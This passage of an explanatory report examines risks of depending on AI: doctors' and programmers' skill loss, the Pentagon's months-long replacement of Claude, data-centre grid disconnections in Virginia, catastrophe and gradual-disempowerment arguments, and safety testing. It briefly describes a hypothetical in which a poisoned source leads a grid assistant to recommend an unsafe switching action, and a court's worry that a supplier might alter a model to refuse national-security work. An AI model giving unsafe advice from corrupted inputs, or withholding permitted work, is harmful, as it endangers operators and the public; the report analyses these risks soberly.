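| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but did not measurably help the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase also came on average 17 months after the first, so the experience they gained in between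 could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

That would be good news for a hospital that stops using its software permanently, but less so for one that loses it for a day. In an outage, doctors who are used to the AI suddenly have to work without it, which is closer to the Polish situation. The Norwegian figures are averages over months of work, so a bad first week might not show up in them. However, Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using it for other patients. The Polish result gives hospitals reason to measure their own doctors' performance,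 but it is too early to assume that AI makes doctors worse.

### Programmers who learn with an assistant

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills it requires. To test this, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library they had not used before. The assistant could produce complete, correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library's concepts.

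Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. In three groups, people asked about concepts or had the assistant explain its code, and the groups' average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people let the assistant do most of the writing or debugging, and the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more able or curious programmers may have asked better questions.

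The experiment lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It measured only what people learned about one library, so it cannot show whether years of work with AI leave engineers unable to repair a system by hand. Two other studies had similar findings. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once they could no longer get it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, though not among users who had reached the rosters of elite contests. In both studies people chose how much to use AI, so weaker learners may have relied on it more.

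In a counterexample from medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies without it, though the study covered only six doctors. A plausible explanation is that colonoscopy software shows trainees what to look for by drawing a box around a growth but leaves them to handle the instrument, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole task.

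### A small average loss that falls everywhere at once

Suppose AI raises a hospital's detection rate by 4 percentage points on the 99% of days when it works. On the other 1%, lost practice lowers the rate by 6 points compared with the time before AI. The 6 points are the Polish figure and the rest is invented. The average change is

0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 6 = 3.9 points

So the hospital gains almost as much as it would if the software never failed. If the AI is missing on a share *f* of days, and the hospital gains *g* on each day it works and loses *l* on each day it is missing, the average daily change is (1 − *f*)*g* − *fl*. This reaches zero when *f* = *g*/(*g* + *l*), which here is 40%. By this average, the software would be worth having even if it failed one day in three.

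Suppose 100 hospitals each do 20 colonoscopies a day. If they have separate suppliers whose outages fall on different days, about one hospital is without AI on a typical day, and its doctors miss about one patient whom they would have caught before they started using AI. If all 100 share a supplier, they all have AI for 99 days and lose it on the hundredth, when their doctors miss 120 such patients. The average number of missed patients per day is the same in both cases.

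The difference hardly matters for colonoscopies, because hospitals can postpone them until the software is back, but it matters a lot for emergency care. If one hospital takes too long to read brain scans, ambulances can go to the next hospital, unless it has the same supplier and the same problem.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to replace an AI model that many systems already use. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Defense Department insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes".

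On 27 February, President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to move its work to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. The war on Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Anthropic's Claude in the war, according to Fortune (2026).

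People who knew the systems expected replacing Claude to be slow. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to other models (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, thought that certifying replacements for military networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns*. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users delayed the switch because they considered Claude better than the alternatives, and that others prepared to go back to it once the dispute ended.

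The official deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes two causes of delay that had little to do with the quality of the models. Each level of the hierarchy needed time to write its own instructions, and the Air Force took about a month and a half to issue an order less than a page long. Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know which model a product uses.

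Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September and that Maven had moved months earlier. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre, said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The replacement had taken a little over seven months.

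That is much faster than Saunders expected, so the Pentagon was less locked in than it seemed in March. It also had advantages that few hospitals or power companies have. It could order its contractors to comply, and rival suppliers wanted the work. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. Most importantly, Claude kept working during the handover. The episode suggests that a rich and powerful customer can replace a model in months, but it doesn't show that any customer can do so within hours.

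It is also unclear how much harm the change did. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said it had not hindered operations. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. Both men had reasons to present the switch as a success, and neither offered measurements.

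The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts added to the uncertainty by ruling differently on each designation. A federal judge in California struck down one in August (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other two to one in September. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling. Whoever is right, a customer that depends on one model also depends on its supplier's future decisions, and the supplier can lose that customer for reasons unrelated to the model's performance.

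### Outages and second suppliers

A technical failure can cut off an AI service without warning. The 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and many other services, although ChatGPT may have recovered sooner. An AI company's customers can therefore lose access to its model because of a fault at another company with which they have no contract.

The obvious remedy is a second supplier. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute. In August the department added ChatGPT and Grok to an internal portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A customer that uses several models has to certify each one, connect it to its own systems and train staff to use it. If Saunders is roughly right about certification, the customer has to do most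 of this work long before an outage.

A backup supplier may still be unavailable when needed. Two AI suppliers that rent computers from the same cloud company can fail at the same time. When a large provider fails, its customers may all turn to the same few rivals and overload them. Different models also often share some errors, so a second model protects better against outages than against wrong answers. A customer can test for some of these problems by sending all its work to the backup for an hour on a quiet day.

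A second supplier also does not preserve human skill. If it works well, staff will work without AI even less often and will be less prepared if both suppliers fail.

### Drills and manual capacity

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Operators can learn how a plant behaves on a simple simulator, but they need an expensive, realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general ways of solving problems. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Some operators apparently wanted the practice, since managers at one plant had to be present at night to stop operators from switching to manual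 control.

Drills are hard to justify by their effect on a hospital's average results. In the colonoscopy example, the loss on days without AI lowers the average by only 0.06 points. If doctors practise on real patients, each practice examination gives up the 4-point gain from AI. Even if practice prevented the whole loss, it would raise the average only if it took up less than about one examination in 66. A hospital that looks only at its own average will therefore tend not to run drills. The better arguments for them are that a shared outage would affect every hospital on the same day, and that a doctor who can find growths unaided is more likely to notice one that the software has missed. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid depriving patients of the gain from AI, but it would still take up doctors' time.

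None of the studies above tested a drill, and the Polish result is slightly discouraging. Those doctors each did about 34 examinations without AI in the three months after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If the fall was real, some unaided work was not enough to prevent it. They may have lacked feedback, which Bainbridge considered necessary for developing this kind of knowledge. A doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out, but would find out at once in a drill that used recordings with known growths.

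An experiment with novice programmers suggests a demanding drill for companies. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), participants had 90 minutes to build an application. The researchers then switched off the AI without warning, planted a fault in the code and gave them 30 minutes to repair it by hand. A company could run the same test on a copy of its own system to learn whether its staff can fix the system as well as run it.

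Retained manual capacity, meaning enough trained people and working equipment to run the service without AI, is the most complete fallback and probably the most expensive. The organisation must pay every day for people it may need only a few times a year, and it often bought the AI to employ fewer of them. It makes sense to keep this capacity first for work that cannot be interrupted or delayed. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically, which requires no human skill. Where a failure would develop within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought, as Perrow did, that nobody should build the system.

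## Whether such failures could become catastrophic

Whether any AI-dependent systems are too dangerous to build depends on how bad their failures could be. The deadliest failure described so far, the strike on Minab, killed about 156 people, and the outages of November 2026 mostly ended within a day. A catastrophe here means a failure that kills very large numbers of people or leaves much of a country without power, payments or medical care for weeks. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers.

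The argument that reliance on AI could cause a catastrophe by accident has five steps:

1. Hospitals, banks, utilities and other services come to rely on the same few AI models or cloud providers.
2. One weakness in a shared component disables many of these services at once.
3. Their failures cause further failures in services that had nothing wrong with them.
4. The people and equipment that once took over can no longer carry the load.
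5. Repairs take longer than people can manage without the services.

There is some evidence for each step, but nobody has seen all five in one event.

| Step | Best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | An AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted ChatGPT, Venmo and many other services | It is unclear how many essential functions rely on the same AI model |
| One weakness, many failures | A faulty security update stopped computers around the world in 2024 | The update was conventional software |
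| Cascades | A power cut in San Francisco stopped robotaxis, and one of them delayed an ambulance | The effects stayed within one city |
| Weaker fallbacks | Doctors in Poland found fewer growths without AI after its introduction | A larger Norwegian study found no clear lasting loss |
| Slow recovery | The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude | Claude kept working in the meantime |

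The whole chain can be unlikely even if every step is plausible. If each of the five steps had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32. If the chance of too slow a recovery were only 1 in 100, the overall chance would fall to 1 in 1,600. These odds are invented, but they show how much the overall chance depends on recovery. The steps also affect one another. For example, a cascade that cuts off the repair crews' phones makes a slow recovery more likely.

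### Failures that coincide and failures that spread

Step two is a common-mode failure and step three is a cascade. They are easy to confuse because both end with many services down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, notes that several services failing together does not prove a cascade. Using different components helps against the shared weakness behind a common-mode failure, while spare capacity and the ability to disconnect a failing part help against a cascade.

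In the colonoscopy example, sharing a supplier did not change the average number of missed patients. The analysis gives the general rule. If *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the losses in *n* services, then

E[*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ] = E[*L*₁] + … + E[*L*ₙ]

whether or not the failures are linked.

Coinciding failures raise the average damage if losing two services at once is worse than losing them on separate days, for example because people who cannot pay cannot buy generator fuel. Suppose power and payments each fail on one day in 100, and either failure alone does one unit of damage. If a double failure does ten units, the average damage is about 0.021 units a day when the failures are independent and 0.1 when they always coincide. Assessing each service separately would miss this fivefold difference.

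Even a very widespread failure need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. It argues that widespread failure does not establish any of them, and that failing to recover within a limited period does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why people living far apart, in very different circumstances, would all fail to adapt. The analysis is conceptual and estimates no probabilities, but it seems right on this point. All five steps together would lead to a catastrophe, but it would take a further argument to show that the catastrophe would be existential.

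### The data centres that left the grid

A failure in the electricity supply could cascade because almost every other service, including AI, needs power. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand suddenly disappeared from the grid in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares a loss of this size to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning.

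The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the trouble to a lightning arrester that failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then repeatedly tried to reconnect it from both ends. Because the fault was permanent, the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

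Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries, flywheels or generators. Many also count the dips and are typically set to move to backup power after three in a minute, then stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

This was an emergent failure, since the line's equipment and the data centres' counters all worked as designed. By NERC's timings, no minute contained more than four dips, so counters set to five would not have reacted. However, a higher setting exposes the data centre's equipment to more dips before it is protected.

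When demand disappears, power stations briefly produce more than customers use, so the frequency of the current rises above its normal 60 hertz and the voltage rises too. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC found no serious danger to the grid but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

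A similar event in February 2025 involved about 1,500 MW according to PJM, which runs the region's grid, or 1,800 MW according to NERC's chief engineer. On 22 July 2026, a cable came loose from its fitting on another line, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts properly. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power, the largest such event PJM has experienced. The local utility, Dominion, lost about 22% of the demand in its zone.

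The 2026 event also included a cascade. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that a first group of data centres disconnected, removing 2,970 MW of demand and raising the voltage. The high voltage then caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect. The two figures add up to slightly more than the overall drop that PJM measured. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centres were back on the grid within half an hour. These findings are preliminary.

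The sizes of the two groups give a rough idea of how the cascade might have grown. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of another 0.37. If every wave caused a further one in the same ratio *r*, the total loss would be

first wave ÷ (1 − *r*)

or about 4,700 MW, and the cascade would die out. If *r* were 1 or more, the waves would continue until no sensitive data centres remained on the grid. In July the losses stopped after the second wave, and automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down. One event is not enough to estimate *r* properly, and it could be higher in a region with more data centres.

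In September 2025, the regulator NERC sent grid companies a list of recommended practices because planning studies had not predicted the losses (NERC, 2026). NERC's second alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), reports that the companies' answers showed they generally lacked adequate procedures. Issued on 4 May 2026, it sets out seven "essential actions". The matter is urgent because demand can disappear within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). However, the actions are not mandatory, and companies that ignore them face no penalty, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

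On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that drafts had passed their final ballot by mid-October. The standards would cover computing sites that use 50 MW or more and connect at 100 kV or above. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

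NERC's first standards do not specify what dips a data centre must withstand without disconnecting from the grid. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes PJM's own filing, which is meant to keep data centres connected during a disturbance and so deals more directly with what went wrong in July.

### If AI and the grid come to need each other

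AI already depends on the power grid, and the dependence may become mutual. According to Dominion's part of Wharton's presentation, data centre demand equals 27% of the utility's previous record peak, though data centres do much besides AI.

The evidence for the second is much thinner. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on critical infrastructure, gives a hypothetical example in which a grid company uses an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. An attacker corrupts a source the assistant draws on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, which a tired operator accepts. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays the repair. Although the example involves an attack, an outdated manual could have the same effect, much as an old wiki page misled the engineer at Amazon.

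If the grid and AI came to depend strongly on each other, a grid fault could cut off the AI tools that operators use to control the grid, and slower control would then make the fault worse. So far, backup power has largely prevented this. In 2024 and 2026, the data centres disturbed the grid because they acted so quickly to protect their own computers, and those computers could keep running.

A long regional blackout would be harder. To restart a dead grid, engineers begin with a few power stations that can start without outside electricity. They connect these to nearby lines and then add customers in small groups, so that supply and demand stay matched. Suppose the program that works out the safe order runs in a data centre inside the blackout. The operators would then need several things:

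- The data centre needs backup power for as long as the restart takes. NERC's review notes that the larger battery systems are meant to last only until a generator starts, and the generator needs fuel.
- The control room needs a working connection to the data centre, so the communications network also needs backup power.
- Someone has to deliver more fuel if the restart takes too long, possibly while pumps and payment systems are down.

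If the fuel runs out first, the operators need their program to restore electricity but can't get it back without electricity. They could give the data centre power early in the restart, but a site that uses 50 MW or more is difficult for a small and fragile network to supply. NERC's review warns that large users can cause problems even on a healthy grid if they reconnect in an uncontrolled way.

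A simpler way to avoid the deadlock is to keep a copy of the program on control-room computers with their own generator, or to keep enough staff who can do the restart by hand. The deadlock is hypothetical, and a company can prevent it by deciding in advance where essential tools will run. The danger is that nobody makes that decision, because a remote tool works well on ordinary days.

### Recovery, diversity and repair

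The best evidence against the argument is that services have come back quickly. Microsoft restored its email in about a day in November, and AWS recovered from its October 2025 outage in 15 hours. San Francisco's robotaxis were carrying passengers again in most of the city the next day.

These recoveries are reassuring about ordinary outages but less so about rare ones. If one outage in 33 were beyond repair, a run of 100 recoveries would still happen about 5% of the time. People and services outside the failed systems also helped a great deal. Microsoft's engineers had electricity, and San Francisco had human taxi drivers. Nobody knows how quickly Microsoft would have recovered if power and telephones had failed on the same day.

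Differences between systems also limit the damage but, as with the banks' models, only if they are relevant to the fault. The Virginia data centres used several designs of backup equipment, some of which would normally have returned to the grid within moments. But the counter that disconnects a site after three dips can work with more than one of these designs, so a shared setting can undo much of the benefit of buying different machines.

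AI could also speed up recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that AI can help essential services detect problems and respond to disruption, and that good fallbacks and varied systems can make a highly automated economy more stable. An AI tool might have helped Microsoft's engineers write their new update sooner. This benefit could be large in most outages, but it is least dependable when the failure has also made the AI unavailable.

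This evidence makes it quite plausible that an accident could leave a region without essential services for days. The case for a longer catastrophe depends mostly on whether several sectors could fail together while their fallbacks were weak, and the case for a permanent one is weaker still. However, some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single large failure.

### Damage that accumulates

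*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, it happens abruptly, typically because an AI system far more capable than people pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until even a modest event can trigger an irreversible collapse.

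In her main example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have already weakened trust and institutions. Blackouts on three continents then set off economic crashes, riots and wars. A deliberate cyberattack causes the blackouts, but the hypothesis requires only some triggering event, so an accidental blackout could have the same effect.

The most serious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to doubt that a collapse would stay local, but it gives much less support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Economies also recovered from the pandemic.

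Even so, the hypothesis is a reason to be cautious about the record of quick recoveries. Those recoveries happened with today's staff, spare parts and public trust. If reliance on AI slowly reduces these, past outages will be a poor guide to future ones. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring how harms combine across sectors, which would be useful even to someone who doubts that those harms could cause extinction.

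Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, explains how the wearing down might happen without anyone choosing it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described two categories of structural risk, one in which existing pressures shape AI and one in which AI changes the situation around it. Kilian adds a third, feedback loops between the two. In one such loop, companies hurry to keep up with rivals, governments invest more because they fear falling behind, and the new money makes the companies hurry more.

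This category may be too broad to distinguish many risks from others. Kilian notes that some researchers consider most AI risks structural, and he concedes that such risks are hard to disentangle and are clearer as a perspective. He therefore looks for the underlying forces, which he takes to be trust, power and incentives, and traces them from individuals up to states. This approach helps explain why all the hospitals in a region might drop their fallbacks in the same decade, but not how likely that is. Kilian suggests using simulations and scenario exercises to learn more.

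### Losing control while everything works

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to permanent harm that doesn't require an outage. Its argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

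If AI does most of the work, the second reason disappears and the first becomes weaker. Workers lose the power to strike, and consumers lose the wages they spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each company or government that keeps people in charge also risks losing to a rival that does not. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say in what the economy does. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

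Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice such a failure and stop it by arguing that the pressures spread from one system to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* responds to critics who expect states to correct markets, or culture to correct states. Each correction is reasonable on its own, but a falling need for people weakens markets, states and culture at the same time, which is in effect a common-mode failure of three safeguards that look independent.

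Another possible answer is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would warn them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system faithful is not enough, and their view has some support because competition can stop people from acting on a warning. A faithful adviser might tell every company director that the economy is heading somewhere bad, but also that their company will go bankrupt if it stops automating. The argument is weaker if governments can make all competitors slow down together. It also assumes that AI will replace people in almost every role, whereas earlier machines took over narrower tasks and left people to find other work.

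Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues more generally for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse, when strikes, political movements and changes of mind have often reversed trends in the past. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries, but she does not explain in much detail why they would eventually stop working. Jedlička does not conclude that opposition makes the future safe, because fear of AI could itself cause sudden upheaval, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

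The events in Virginia are a small test of how well correction works. NERC, FERC and PJM each responded in the kind of way that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios. But in the two years after the first event, the largest loss grew about two and a half times, and the NERC standard that would require data centres to stay connected was still about a year away.

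## What testing and safety cases can show

The grid companies' planning studies did not predict that data centres would disconnect together, and Microsoft's load tests missed the defect that later disabled most of its gateway servers. Both were failures of assurance, the work of justifying confidence, before and during use, that a system is safe enough. Running a system and counting its failures can provide this confidence, but it takes far too long when failures must be very rare.

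### How long a test must last

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *λ* failures an hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is

e^(−*λn*)

When *λn* equals 3, this chance is about 5%. So if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would have passed the test less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

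| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

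The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that 10,000 copies of a program with that failure rate, all running at once, would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They also considered whether fixing bugs during testing would help. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

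Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing improves a program more slowly over time because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

They also found that if an observer knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who expects much more than this needs other grounds for trusting the program.

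### From hours to miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Strigini (2021) called this "not news", since the 1993 work had already established the principle.

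The 275 million miles are a minimum. If the fleet has one fatal crash during testing, it needs about 435 million miles for the same confidence. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would need to count about 96 deaths, and a safer car would have to drive even farther to reach that number. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes several estimates in the billions for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the 275 million figure does not use the bell curve, and the approximation is reasonable for 96 deaths.

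Lesser harms are easier to measure because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the crashes it must report to the federal government with police records of human crashes in the same counties. The comparison covers only passenger vehicles on similar kinds of road, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries of any severity, but not the other two in this table.

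| Outcome, whoever was at fault | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% fewer |

(The numbers of crashes follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.)

Luck is unlikely to explain this difference. Three serious crashes is a small count, but even the top of its 95% range, about nine, would be 85% below the human figure. The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars, as the company has operated them, have been in far fewer injury crashes than the average driver in those places.

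The average driver is a fairly low standard, since the human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data for a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Some Waymo cars also travel with nobody inside to be hurt. That probably explains only a little of the difference, because airbags deploy in an empty car too and the airbag results are also good.

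The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also excludes any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if somebody alleges that the car contributed. The exclusion is fair because police records treat human drivers the same way, but it hides some of the harm a badly placed car can do.

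Waymo has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but the company says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Kalra and Paddock also assumed no deaths over that distance and used a national average that includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles.

Another difficulty is that Waymo keeps changing its software and its territory. Its record combines every version that has carried passengers or driven between trips. In June, Waymo (2026) published results for 220 million miles driven through March, which included Atlanta for the first time. The fleet then added about 17 million miles a month. A new version would already be on the road with the public before it could pass the 3/*n* test. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, it would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which would take less than a month if the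 whole fleet used it. The same test for deaths would take 16 months, and Waymo might well have replaced the version by then.

Waymo accepts that its record cannot establish whether a new version is safe enough to release. For that it relies on a safety case.

### A short safety case for a driverless car

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The use and setting have to be stated precisely because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) puts it, "No system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions."

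Suppose a company wants to release version 7 of its car. Its main claim is that the car can carry passengers without a driver on mapped city streets in Phoenix, in dry weather, and will have less than half as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver there. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in Phoenix at 0.10 serious crashes per million miles, so to support the claim by road testing alone, the company would have to drive 60 million miles without a serious crash. It instead divides the main claim into smaller claims that it can support before release.

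| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows how the car could hurt someone | A study of hazards and past crashes | The study omits something that has never happened before |
| The car notices people and vehicles in time | Tests on recorded and staged scenes | The scenes include too few unusual sights |
| It keeps a safe distance from whatever it notices | Stopping-distance calculations and track tests | The tyres grip less well than the calculations assume |
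| It stops safely if its main software fails | Test drives in which engineers switch parts of the software off | A stopped car can itself be dangerous |
| It drives only in dry weather | Forecasts and a rain sensor | A storm arrives in the middle of a trip |

The argument is the reason the smaller claims together establish the main one. In this case, the company argues that a serious crash would require an unknown hazard, an unseen person, a bad manoeuvre, a software failure or the wrong weather, and that it has made each of these rare enough.

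A critic can challenge any piece of evidence or the argument itself. For example, a critic might point out that a passenger could open a door into the path of a cyclist. If the hazard study missed this, the first claim is false. If the study included it, the argument is still incomplete, because none of the other four claims deals with doors. The company then has to add a claim about doors and find evidence for it.

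Small doubts also add up. If the company is 99% sure of each of the five claims, it may be only 95% sure that all of them are true.

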